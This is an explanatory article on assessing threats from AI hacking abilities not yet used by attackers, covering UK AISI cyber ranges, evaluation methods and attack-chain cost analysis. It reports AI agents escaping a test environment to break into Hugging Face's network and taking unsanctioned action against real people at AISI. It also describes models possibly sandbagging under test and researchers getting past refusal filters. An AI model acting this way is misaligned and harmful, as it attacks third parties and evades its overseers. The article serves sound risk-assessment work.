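# Assessing threats from AI capabilities that exist but are not yet in use

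## What a threat assessment is, and why unused capabilities are hard to assess

A threat assessment is a judgement of who could do what harm to whom, how likely the harm is and how soon it could come. Governments, armies and companies make these judgements before they decide what to protect and how much to spend on it. They can usually draw on evidence such as earlier attacks or a known enemy's habits. With artificial intelligence (AI), however, researchers can now often show that a system does a dangerous task well, sometimes better than skilled people, when no attacker is known to use it for that task. The assessor then has hardly any evidence about potential attackers, despite having a good deal about the system.

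### Capability, intent and opportunity

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Cyber Primer* (2022) bases the level of threat on three factors: capability, intent and opportunity. Capability is what an adversary can do and sustain. Intent is why the adversary might act, which some adversaries declare and analysts must otherwise infer from what they observe. Opportunity is an opening to act, which may come from a change in the surroundings or from the adversary's own preparation. The primer calls the threat the "sum" of these factors, but the word should not be taken arithmetically, because a gang with every skill and a strong motive poses no present threat to a target it cannot reach. The primer itself notes that a capability may exist without the intent or opportunity to use it.

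The US standards institute NIST uses almost the same division. Its *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012) has assessors judge the likelihood of a hostile act over a stated period, such as the next six months, from the adversary's intent, capability and targeting.

Risk is broader than threat because it also includes the target's weaknesses and the harm that would follow. *Definition of Risk*, from the US emergency-management agency FEMA, gives a common formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence. The same intruder poses a much larger risk to a hospital that keeps its only copy of patient records on one neglected server than to a hospital that can restore its records overnight.

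Most of the evidence on unused AI capabilities comes from computer security, which has its own vocabulary. A vulnerability is a weakness in a system, or in the procedures around it, that an attacker could use. An exploit is the code or method that uses a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's maker has had no time to fix, usually because the maker does not know about it. A patch is a software change that removes a vulnerability. A red team is a group that attacks a system, with its owner's permission, to find weaknesses before real attackers do. An AI agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser, with little human supervision.

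### The question in 2018

The general question of what attackers might do with AI goes back to a workshop in Oxford in February 2017. A year later, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Brundage, Avin and colleagues (2018) asked which attacks to expect soon if nobody built adequate defences. They considered only technology that researchers had already demonstrated or that seemed plausible within five years, a window that closed in 2023. Their description of AI is out of date, since the impressive systems of the day classified photographs and played Go. Their argument is still worth following because it starts from general properties of AI systems and doesn't depend on a record of past attacks.

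The two most important of those properties are efficiency and scalability. Brundage and colleagues call a system efficient if, once trained, it does a task faster or more cheaply than a person could. They call it scalable if adding computing power or making more copies of it will get more of the task done. They infer that such systems expand existing threats by letting more people afford a given attack, letting those who could already carry it out do so more often, and making it worthwhile to attack victims who were previously not worth the labour. Their example was spear phishing, sending fraudulent messages tailored to one person, which had been expensive because somebody skilled had to research each victim.

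They also expected new threats. Some would come from AI doing what no human team could, such as steering every drone in a swarm. Others would come from weaknesses in AI systems. For example, a few altered pixels in the image of a stop sign might make a self-driving car misread it. Finally, they expected the typical attack to become more effective, more finely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI. So far, AI has mostly expanded existing threats. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), which reviewed evidence published before December 2025, concluded that in computer security AI had mainly accelerated or scaled up known methods of attack.

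An invented scenario in the 2018 work illustrates this problem. Neural networks improve the automated search for software flaws. Big corporations and parts of some Western governments adopt the technique and become safer. After a year or two, criminal groups adopt it too and extort money from tens of millions of people, most of them owners of older phones and laptops. Until then the capability works but does no harm, so a planner who counts attacks finds none.

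### No attacks to count

Counting past events is a reasonable method when events are plentiful and conditions stay much the same. UK government guidance on threat assessment includes looking into previous attacks on the organisation or on similar ones. NIST is more cautious, and has assessors use historical evidence for accidents, such as human error and hardware failure, but intent, capability and targeting for hostile acts. Hostile acts differ from accidents because attackers react to defences. NIST uses the term "threat shifting" for the ways adversaries respond to a new defence, such as waiting, picking a softer target, adding resources or changing their method.

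A short period without attacks is weak evidence that attacks are rare. Suppose that attacks arrive at random, at a steady rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in T years is then e^(−λT), and an assessor who has seen none can rule out, with 95% confidence, only rates above about 3/T. Five years without an attack rule out rates above 0.6 a year. But if the capability appeared two months ago, the absence of attacks since then rules out only rates above 18 a year. Even this overstates what the method can show, because the formula assumes a steady rate and a new capability tends to change the rate.

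FEMA's formula multiplies threat by the target's vulnerability and the harm an attack would cause. If an assessor uses the frequency of past attacks as the threat value, an unused capability gets a zero, and the calculated risk is zero however vulnerable the target or severe the harm. The error comes from assuming that nobody will carry out such an attack because nobody has yet, not from the multiplication.

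A lack of reported attacks also doesn't show that no attacks have happened. *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (Generous, Cook and Pruet, 2025), a paper from Los Alamos, the US nuclear weapons laboratory, argues that a lack of public disclosure should not reassure anyone, because a state with a strategic breakthrough would try to keep it secret. This is right, but it shows only that a lack of reports is weak evidence of safety, not that it is evidence of danger. An assessor who treats every month without reports as a sign of concealment has no way to lower the threat estimate.

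An assessor with no attacks to count might instead extrapolate from the technology's past progress. Generous and colleagues describe cases where this would have failed badly. Between 1994 and 2016, the accuracy of the best predictions for the most complex proteins in a recurring scientific competition rose from about 14% to 32%. At that pace, predictions would not have reached the accuracy that the AI system AlphaFold soon achieved until the 2070s. Generous and colleagues chose their cases afterwards, from among AI's successes, so the cases show that extrapolation can be wrong by decades but not how often it is. Such errors still have serious consequences for defence planning, which they describe as depending on two timelines, one for building defences and one for the advance of science. They expect AI to put the two out of step. Construction of the US Navy's first Columbia-class submarine,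 for instance, began in 2020, and the submarine is due in 2031. The class is meant to serve until late in the century.

That leaves direct measurement of what AI systems can do, which is also underdeveloped. The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid review for US decision makers, found that AI's cybersecurity abilities are advancing faster than they can be measured, and that no widely accepted framework exists for evaluating them. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma", in which policymakers who act early may entrench measures that do not work, while those who wait for conclusive data may leave society exposed.

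### Four ways to be unused

"Not yet in use" covers several situations, and they differ in what stands between the capability and an attack.

The developer may hold the model back. Bengio and colleagues point to AI systems that companies run internally and that outsiders neither use nor understand. Attackers cannot reach such a model, so they lack the opportunity to use it. Outside assessors cannot reach it either, and may first learn what it can do when the company releases it or a rival releases an equally capable one.

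In other cases the developer offers the model but restricts access or adds safeguards. Google DeepMind lets only selected researchers use AlphaProteo, a system that designs new proteins, and Anthropic confined Claude Mythos Preview, a model with strong hacking abilities, to selected organisations in April 2026. Filters that refuse dangerous requests are a looser barrier. Bengio and colleagues report that researchers have got past such filters by claiming a legitimate purpose or using alternative terms. In these cases the capability is known, and the assessor has to judge how long the barrier will hold and against whom.

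The ability may also go unused in a model that is available to anyone, because nobody has built the tools that bring it out. A language model on its own produces text. Additional software, known as scaffolding, lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. Bengio and colleagues cite reports that outside groups used scaffolding to reveal more hacking ability in some models than pre-release tests had measured. Giving a model more computing time per question can have a similar effect. The engineering needed to bring out an ability is of unknown difficulty, and an attacker could do it as well as anyone. A model's failure on a test is therefore weak evidence that it lacks the ability, and Bengio and colleagues accept that testers can rarely prove with high confidence that a system cannot do a particular dangerous task.

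Lastly, a capability may be in everyday use by people who mean no harm. Software for biology and chemistry is the clearest example. Bengio and colleagues describe an early demonstration in which researchers took a tool for making molecules less toxic and, with trivial changes, used it to make them more toxic. Such tools are widely available, and a survey of 375 biological AI tools found safeguards of any kind on only 3%. Thousands of people have already downloaded such software, so developers can't prevent misuse by withholding or recalling it. Misuse is instead limited by a lack of intent, or of the materials and laboratory skill needed for the rest of the work, so the assessor learns more from studying people and supplies than from testing the software again.

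### What "better than humans" does and does not imply

A claim that an AI system outperforms people applies only to a particular task, group of people and set of conditions. Bengio and colleagues report that OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of domain experts at troubleshooting virology laboratory protocols. Someone with a failed experiment could therefore probably get better advice from the model than from most of those experts, if the problem resembled those in the test. The result does not show that the model, or a novice using it, could produce a virus, because doing well at one step of an attack is weak evidence of being able to do the others. Producing a virus also requires equipment, regulated materials and the successful execution of complex procedures, and experts disagree about how much of a barrier these requirements still are.

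AI systems' abilities are more uneven than people's. An assessor can't safely assume that a system that does a hard task well can also do an easier one, whereas a person who can repair a jet engine can nearly always change a tyre. Brundage and colleagues observed that systems that outperform humans can also fail in ways a human never would, and Bengio and colleagues later called this pattern "jagged". Leading models of 2025 answered graduate-level science questions but miscounted the objects in a picture, and a pop-up advertisement could derail an agent in the middle of a task.

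Building defences on any particular gap of this kind would be a mistake. Bengio and colleagues report that most experts thought AI at the end of 2025 could not solve mathematical problems that need novel insight. Within a year, AI systems had proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. The unevenness of AI capabilities is a reason to test each step of an attack separately, and to repeat the tests with each new model.

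A system worse than the experts can still be dangerous, because many cheap attempts can make up for a low chance of success on each. If an attempt costs c and succeeds with probability p, a success costs c/p on average. Generous and colleagues imagine half a dozen mathematicians looking for a new way to factor large numbers, a problem whose difficulty protects some widely used codes. They put the cost of one promising idea from such a team at perhaps a million dollars, and the cost of generating and testing a thousand ideas with AI at a few hundred. At 30 cents an idea, the AI's ideas could be about three million times less likely to work and still cost no more per success. These prices are illustrative, and the calculation assumes that the AI has some chance of success and that its ideas are not just rewordings of one another. It also assumes a cheap way to tell success from failure. Factoring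 has one, since anybody can check an answer by multiplying the factors together. Biology mostly lacks such a test. AI-generated protein designs often fail, and researchers find out which ones work by making and testing them in a laboratory.

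## Measuring what an AI system can do compared with skilled people

Success at hacking, like success at factoring, is easy to check, since an attacker either obtains the password or does not. Evaluators can therefore run an AI system against the same target many times and let a program count the successes. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, has tested the hacking abilities of AI models since 2023, the year it was founded. Its targets now range from short puzzles to a simulated company network with strong protections.

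### How a measurement works

An evaluator starts by choosing tasks that resemble some part of an attack. People with a stated level of skill then attempt the same tasks under stated conditions, and their performance is the human baseline. The evaluator must also choose the prompts, tools, computing time and extra training used to bring out what the model can do, which is called elicitation. A model can succeed at a task on one attempt and fail on the next, so the evaluator must run each task several times. The evaluator then reports how often the model succeeded, how long it took and how much it cost.

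AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5, limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, would succeed 80% of the time at hacking tasks that take human experts 16 minutes, so long as the tasks resemble those in AISI's collection. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. The 16 minutes is the model's "time horizon". It describes how hard the tasks are for people, and the model may need much more or much less time.

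### Human baselines

AISI grades its isolated tasks by how much experience a person would need to complete them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* ties the apprentice tier to less than a year of experience and the expert tier to ten years or more. These grades are quick to assign but imprecise, because ten years of securing bank networks may be little help with an unfamiliar encryption scheme.

Timing people is more exact than estimating how long they would take. AISI timed human experts on more than a third of the tasks it uses to measure models' time horizons, and relied on experts' estimates for the rest. Errors in the estimates carry over to the result, so if every task really took half the estimated time, the model's time horizon would also be half as long. The human baselines are weakest for long tasks, which most closely resemble serious attacks. Only six of the tasks take experts eight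 hours or more, and AISI has few human timings for them.

Which people to compare an AI system with depends on the threat. An assessor worried about a state's hacking unit needs to know how the system compares with experienced teams, while one worried about teenagers needs to know what a beginner could do alone. Even with a good human baseline, an hour of a model's work can't be treated as equal to an hour of a person's, because models' abilities are so uneven.

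### Elicitation and computing budget

A model may fail a test only because it reached its computing limit. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) compares a tight limit to testing a human expert under severe time pressure. The researchers gave six models five sets of tasks, mostly in software, mathematics and medicine, and added AISI's earlier results on two sets of hacking tasks. In the main experiment, each attempt could use between 5 and 30 million tokens, roughly ten to a thousand times the usual limits. When the record of an attempt grew too long for the model to take in, the software replaced the earlier part with a summary. The model could submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the attempts, it was told after each submission whether the answer was correct, and in the other half, it was told only that the answer had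 been saved.

Larger budgets substantially improved results on several task sets, including the hacking tasks. Newer models also made better use of large budgets, so a fixed limit can hide more of a new model's ability than of an old one's. This is a problem for an assessor, who mainly wants to know what the newest model has added. McFadyen and colleagues deliberately kept their methods simple and regard their results as a lower bound on what such methods can bring out.

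Attackers often automatically get the kind of feedback that half of these attempts included. For example, they can find out whether a stolen password works by trying it. Other steps in an attack don't provide this feedback, and an intruder may never learn that a defender has noticed the break-in.

McFadyen and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish a curve of success against the amount of computing used. The low end of the curve indicates what attackers with little money could do, and the high end what well-funded attackers could do.

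AISI keeps its limit of 2.5 million tokens when measuring time horizons so that it can compare models over several years, and accepts that this understates what they can do. Even with the limit, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did the same on five of them, and on the sixth once AISI removed the limit. Without a limit, the models fail too rarely for AISI to calculate a time horizon, so the results show only a minimum for the models' ability.

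What an AI system can do depends on its tools as well as its computing power. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) argues that testing a model in isolation materially understates the risk, because an attacker would use the model together with its software, tools and freedom to act. Booz Allen is a consultancy that sells cyber services, so it has an interest in the threat being seen as large, but its argument agrees with the evidence on scaffolding.

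### Isolated tasks and cyber ranges

Capture-the-flag challenges are the most common short hacking test. The model must exploit a weakness to retrieve a hidden piece of text, called the flag. AISI has 95 isolated tasks in four tiers, which test skills such as attacking websites, breaking encryption and reverse engineering (working out how a program operates from its finished form). No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. By spring 2026, GPT-5.5 succeeded 71.4% of the time at that level, Mythos Preview 68.6%, GPT-5.4 52.4% and Claude Opus 4.7 48.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

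The gap between GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview is too small to rank them. All four percentages are consistent with 105 attempts per model (21 tasks tried five times each), in which case GPT-5.5 led by three successes. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* put Mythos Preview at 73% in April, so its score has since changed by more than the gap between the two models.

Isolated tasks are easy to repeat and show which skills a model has, but they become less informative over time. According to *GPT-6 Astra*, a blog post by the company noze, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting software flaws, but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The recent flaws may be harder, or the older ones may have been in the model's training data. The two scores alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

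A real attack also takes many steps in sequence, so small failure rates accumulate. A model with a 95% chance of completing each of 32 steps, and no retries, completes all 32 about 19% of the time (0.95³²). At 99% per step, the figure is 72%. A model that detects its mistakes and tries another approach can do much better, but a set of short tasks doesn't test whether it will.

Evaluators test this on a cyber range, a practice computer network where they can safely try whole attacks. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* (Ghanem, 2025) explains that the institute moved to ranges because capture-the-flag challenges lacked realism and complexity and represented defensive monitoring poorly.

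The two kinds of test can give very different impressions of the same model. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the outside evaluator Irregular, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 94% on isolated challenges in attacking networks. The same model failed every attempt at AISI's hardest range. Ranges take months to build, so evaluators have few of them, and a result may depend on the peculiarities of one network.

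### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" simulates a 32-step attack on a small corporate network, from reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. GPT-5.5 finished in 2 of 10 attempts according to Digital Watch, and in 3 of 10 according to AISI's later account. A newer version of Mythos Preview then finished in 6 of 10.

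With only ten attempts, three successes are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But an attacker may not need a high rate. At 30%, five independent attempts give an 83% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.7⁵). This assumes that a failed attempt doesn't alert anyone, which The Last Ones didn't test because it had nobody to alert.

"Cooling Tower" simulates an attack on a control system for industrial machinery. Mythos Preview failed it at first, but AISI cautioned that this did not necessarily mean the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it had got stuck in the simulation's ordinary office-computing sections. A newer version of the model finished Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, so the first result was soon out of date even though Anthropic had not launched a new model. Epoch AI, a research group, traced some of the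 public disagreement about Mythos Preview to people testing different versions.

Both ranges are easier targets than a well-run company. The model starts with access to the network, faces no active defenders, and is not penalized for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself once it had access, and could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended ones.

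### Zero Energy

AISI spent five months building a harder range, "Zero Energy", with the US security company SpecterOps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review the design. Earlier ranges had a weak path deliberately left for the model to find, but this one did not. According to AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the aim was to see whether models could discover and exploit a route that nobody had planted.

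*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) describes a range that imitates the network of a company doing sensitive research, with separately administered corporate, management and research sections. Its protections include a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic, and endpoint protection (software that watches each machine for malicious activity). The model started on a computer with standard hacking tools and a connection to the network, but it had no account on the network. It was told only its objective, which was to control the research section's Windows computers by recovering the stored, scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

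AISI tested three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards switched off. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives these results:

| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost of model use |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

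GPT-6 Astra had a twelfth run, but an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped it, as EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026) explains.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs on this range. A model with a true success rate below 78% would do that less than one time in twenty, which puts Astra's true rate above 78% with 95% confidence. Its fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median figures work out to roughly $11 an hour for use of the model, excluding the labour of setting it up. Without a human baseline for the same network, these figures do not show whether a skilled human team would have been slower.

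The models also worked differently from earlier ones. Zorz reports that AISI found they formed hypotheses about the protected services, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI had not seen this in its earlier ranges. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that AISI had expected the range to hold for much longer. The NCSC responded with *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

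A set-up error changed what the range measured. AISI had meant the models to break into outward-facing computers first, but a misconfigured router let them fake connections that appeared to come from inside the network. They could then directly reach protected internal services, including the domain controllers, which check logins. The runs therefore tested an attacker who is already inside. The Last Ones and Cooling Tower also begin after entry, so none of the three results shows a model getting into a well-protected network from outside. Real networks have misconfigured routers too, and finding one is a useful skill for an attacker. But all the runs used the same flawed network, so they are not independent tests of good defences.

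Zero Energy differed from a well-defended company in other ways. No security staff or AI system responded to the intrusion. AISI had turned off a group of Windows protections, including one for stored login details, because they worked poorly with the range's virtual machines. The computers lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was also small and had no cloud services, which AISI called unusual for an organisation today.

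The results bear on OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability in its own models. A model meets the threshold if it can find and build working zero-day exploits of every severity in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal alone. Constantin reports that, in AISI's view, the results support OpenAI's judgement that both Astra models meet the threshold. Zero Energy is evidence mainly for the second condition, and only if a small network without defenders counts as a hardened target. Irregular found that GPT-6 Astra's abilities did not extend to successful attacks on "fully hardened" targets. The two findings are compatible if the evaluators mean different things by "hardened", so an assessor should check which protections each target had.

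### Errors in both directions

These tests in some ways understate what the models could do when used by an attacker. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress on The Last Ones when it reached 100 million tokens. On Zero Energy, better scaffolding, a larger budget or a person steering the model could have improved the results, and AISI did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker. A skilled intruder might supply an idea that a stuck model lacks, or leave the tedious parts to the model.

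A model that detected it was being tested might also hold back its skills, and its score would then understate what an attacker could get from it. This possibility casts doubt on failures, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's on Zero Energy, but not on successes.

The lack of defenders has the opposite effect, making attacks easier than they would be in practice, and may matter more. A security team that receives an alert can disconnect the affected machine, change passwords and study the intruder's methods. Later attempts then become harder, so an attacker gains less from making many low-effort attempts. During a 15-hour intrusion, the team would have many chances to notice something. In a test range where alarms have no consequences, a model can try hundreds of conspicuous methods and lose only the time they take.

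Isolated tests suggest that stealth has not improved along with the other skills. In Irregular's challenges, GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, against 85% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra scored 52% on evading detection, and Sol scored 51%. These results come from one evaluator's tasks, and a 52% evasion score may still be enough against a company that rarely reads its alerts. Even so, the results make it unsafe to assume that success on Zero Energy would carry over to a closely watched network.

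Other differences could change the result in either direction. Zero Energy had no employees and none of the old equipment that real organisations accumulate. An attacker on a real network would have more to search through and more false leads, but also people to deceive and neglected machines to exploit.

Because the safeguards were switched off, the success rates apply to an attacker who has stolen the model, works for its developer or has found a reliable way past its filters. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) makes clear that these rates do not describe what an ordinary customer could do with the public version.

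An assessor cannot calculate the net effect of these errors, because the tests did not measure their sizes. Further experiments could measure them. For instance, AISI could run the same range with and without a team of defenders, and the difference in success rates would estimate the defenders' effect. In April AISI said it planned ranges with active monitoring and real-time incident response.

### Who can test unreleased models

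Outsiders can test an unreleased model only if its developer lets them. OpenAI gave AISI a pre-release version of GPT-6.2 Astra, which AISI tested from 10 to 13 November 2026. OpenAI launched the model within about a week. Anthropic gave AISI two successive versions of Mythos Preview. In May 2026 AISI announced a collaboration with Microsoft that covers evaluating high-risk capabilities and testing safeguards.

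This access lets evaluators test a model before release and without its filters, which the public can't do. But the developer decides which version they see and when. Four days are enough for a dozen parallel runs, but leave little time to build better tools around the model and try again. Access also varies between companies. AISI's published Zero Energy results cover only OpenAI's models, although AISI expects to test other developers' models in future. Until it does, an assessor has no grounds for assuming that a rival's model would fail.

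### Tests that reached real systems

A cyber range only imitates a real network. The UK Government has warned that models with good benchmark results may still do poorly at detecting and repairing flaws in working software. Its Government Cyber Coordination Centre held weekly hackathons in which teams built their own tools around leading models and searched the government's public code for unknown flaws. AISI spent two weeks using models to look for misconfigurations in a test copy of its own research platform, and found and fixed several real problems. These trials used real code and configurations, but the owners cooperated and the models did not have to avoid detection, so they are a better test of finding weaknesses than of carrying out an attack.

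In July 2026, models being tested also reached systems whose owners had not agreed to take part in the tests. Booz Allen describes how a model discovered new vulnerabilities, escaped its test environment and broke into the working network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI has said Astra was not involved.

The other case happened at AISI, which tests models under deliberately permissive conditions, with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* reports that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems during a routine evaluation. The team found that AI agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action against real people and organisations.

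The consultancy Public Digital (2026) calls the AISI incident "far more mundane" than AI "going rogue", because the agent was working on a complex problem that its testers had set. For a threat assessment, why the agent acted matters less than what it managed to do. The Hugging Face intrusion, though a single case, is enough to remove one doubt about the range results, which is that models might succeed only against targets built for testing.

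Neither incident gives a success rate, which would require knowing how many agents had a similar opportunity and did nothing, or tried and failed. The agents also came across their targets by chance, and these may have been easier than the targets a criminal or a state would choose. No attacker directed either model, so the incidents are evidence of capability but not of intent.

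## Working out how a capability could lead to harm

A model that can take over a practice network threatens a particular bank or hospital only if someone wants to attack that target, gets hold of the model and completes every other step the attack requires. Planners therefore lay out the steps in order, as an attack chain, and ask where in the chain the new capability would help a given attacker.

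The best-known chain in computer security comes from the defence company Lockheed Martin. An attacker studies the target (reconnaissance), prepares malicious code or other tools (weaponization), gets them to the target (delivery), uses a vulnerability to run them (exploitation), secures a lasting foothold (installation), opens a channel for sending orders (command and control) and then steals, spies or destroys (actions on objectives). Because the attack depends on all seven stages, a defender can stop it by blocking any one, and a model that excels at one stage still leaves the attacker to manage the other six.

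### Google DeepMind's framework

In *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) turned the chain into a method for assessing models. They argue that defenders cannot work out what to do from test scores. A high score at reverse engineering, for instance, does not show whether a company should spend money making its software harder to take apart. They think the main danger is that AI could make the expensive stages of an attack cheap, so their method tracks the attacker's costs.

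The method starts with a "basket" of typical attacks, like the basket of goods used to measure inflation. The researchers analysed more than 12,000 attempts to use AI in cyberattacks, along with records of other attacks. They favoured types that were common, severe and likely to benefit from AI, and chose seven: phishing, malware, flooding a service with traffic, intercepting communications, slipping commands into a website's database, planting malicious code in web pages, and attacks that use zero-days.

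For a capability not yet in use, this is the method's weakest point, because records of AI misuse show only what attackers already do with AI. Examples include looking up known vulnerabilities and polishing fraudulent emails. Rodriguez and colleagues want the basket to cover anticipated attacks as well, but all seven published attack types were familiar long before language models. An assessor should add attack chains that nobody has yet carried out, and label them as imagined.

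The researchers next look for the bottlenecks in each chain and choose tests that match them. They used 50 unpublished challenges from the security company Pattern Labs, which a model was unlikely to have seen in training. Some required the model to find and exploit a vulnerability, others to avoid detection or to reach a goal across a simulated network. Finally, the researchers estimate how far the model would reduce the resources an attacker needs at each bottleneck, using evidence such as how long the model takes, how often it succeeds, how much skill its user still needs and how many targets it can handle.

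The researchers tested Gemini 2.0 Flash on the 50 challenges, and it solved 11, including one of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded 40% of the time at avoiding detection and blame, 30% at developing malware, 11% at gathering information and 6% at exploiting vulnerabilities. The researchers judged that AI of that generation would mainly help attackers work faster and attack more widely, without giving them breakthrough abilities. Flynn, Rodriguez and Popa (2025) added in *Evaluating potential cybersecurity threats of advanced AI* that earlier tests had often overlooked how attackers hide and keep their access, two areas where AI could be particularly effective.

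These scores are now out of date. The model could issue only 30 commands per challenge, and later models have very different strengths and weaknesses. In Irregular's tests, GPT-6 Astra was much better at exploiting vulnerabilities than at evading detection. The two sets of tasks differ, so their scores are not directly comparable, but a planner still relying on the 2025 results would badly underestimate how well AI can exploit vulnerabilities. The final step is also unfinished, because Rodriguez and colleagues published success rates and a chart of potential savings, but not what any attack would cost with and without AI.

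### What each stage of an attack costs

The framework's evidence on bottlenecks comes partly from case records kept by Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, and partly from a study in which ten offensive-security experts at Google examined 13 major attacks since 2010, including Stuxnet, WannaCry and SolarWinds. Each expert estimated, for two attacks, how many days every stage would take a typical Google security expert without AI tools. A second expert reviewed each case. The researchers then priced the time at $500,000 a year and called a stage a bottleneck if it made up at least 10% of the total.

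| Stage | Average share of cost | Attacks in which it was a bottleneck |
|---|---|---|
| Weaponization | 35.9% | 9 |
| Reconnaissance | 19.2% | 7 |
| Actions on objectives | 17.6% | 5 |
| Exploitation | 9.8% | 4 |
| Delivery | 8.3% | 4 |
| Command and control | 6.4% | 3 |
| Installation | 3.2% | 2 |

Weaponization cost about $207,000 on average, or five months of one expert's time. If AI made this stage free, an attack whose costs were split across stages in the average proportions would cost 64% as much as before, so a fixed budget would cover about 1.6 times as many attacks. If AI made installation free instead, the same budget would cover only 3% more attacks.

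The study probably misses some bottlenecks. The experts read detailed descriptions of what the attackers had done, so their estimates leave out much of the cost of working out what to do. The cases were also famous attacks that had got a long way, so a stage that defeats most attackers can look cheap because the sample includes only those who got past it. One case can also dominate an average. The "actions on objectives" stage cost $525,000 on average, but only $16,500 without SolarWinds, an espionage campaign discovered in 2020.

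### Why skill at an easy step changes little

A step can also limit attackers by usually failing, even if it is easy to try. Suppose a fraudster targets a company. The fraudster writes a convincing message 90% of the time, and an employee falls for a convincing message 50% of the time. When that happens, the fraudster takes control of the employee's computer 80% of the time, and from there reaches the payment system 50% of the time. The last step, moving the money out before the bank stops the transfer, works 5% of the time. Multiplying these chances gives nine successes per thousand attempts.

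An AI that wrote a convincing message every time, which no person can do, would raise the total from nine to ten. A much less impressive AI that increased the last step's success rate from 5% to 15% would raise the total to 27, even if any professional money launderer could do better. The assessor therefore needs to know how hard each step was before AI, as well as how the AI compares with people.

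A better message might also fool more employees, so an assessor has to check how an improvement affects later steps. An easy step may still be slow. If each message takes a day to research and write, an AI that does the work in seconds lets the fraudster try thousands of companies, and nine successes per thousand becomes a serious problem. Brundage and colleagues expected this effect in spear phishing. In the invented fraud, however, the fraudster would soon run out of the bank accounts and accomplices needed for the last step. Once AI removes one bottleneck, another step becomes the limit, and the assessor has to redo the analysis.

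### Who the attacker is

The bottleneck also depends on the attacker. A gang that launders money for a living might complete the last step of the fraud half the time, and so succeed in 9% of its attempts without any AI. Advice on moving money, which could triple a beginner's successes, would help this gang little. This also limits the Google study, which estimated the cost of attacks for a skilled professional. Exploitation took less than a tenth of that person's effort, but a beginner might never complete that step.

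Planners deal with this by writing actor profiles, which state what a type of attacker knows, owns and can afford. The research organisation RAND devised a widely cited scale of "operational capacity" when it studied how thieves might steal the trained parameters of AI models. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, lists its five levels:

- **OC1:** amateur attempts
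- **OC2:** opportunistic efforts by professionals
- **OC3:** cybercrime syndicates and insiders
- **OC4:** standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions
- **OC5:** top-priority operations by the most capable institutions, such as the best state teams

OC2, for example, covers an operation by one person proficient in information security with a few weeks, up to $10,000 and their own equipment. The levels classify operations, so the same state agency can work at OC4 on a routine job and OC5 on an urgent one.

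The scale is useful when a developer holds a model back, because an outsider must then be able to steal the model as well as use it. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Google DeepMind argues in its safety policy that the people with few or moderate resources who would gain most from AI's help are unlikely to be able to mount a theft at OC3. This argument fails for an open-weight model, since anyone can download it. The developer also can't recall the model, and attackers can remove its safeguards.

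Zhang therefore proposes that developers write explicit actor profiles before they release an open-weight model. He surveyed the safety policies of twelve developers as of April 2026 and found little consistency in how they described attackers. Magic, a developer of coding models, described a talented computer-science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft referred to a "low-skilled actor" without defining the term, and three companies' policies did not describe attackers. Two developers could both report that their models give novices little help, even if they had tested very different novices. Major open-weight developers such as DeepSeek and MiniMax have mostly published nothing on the subject.

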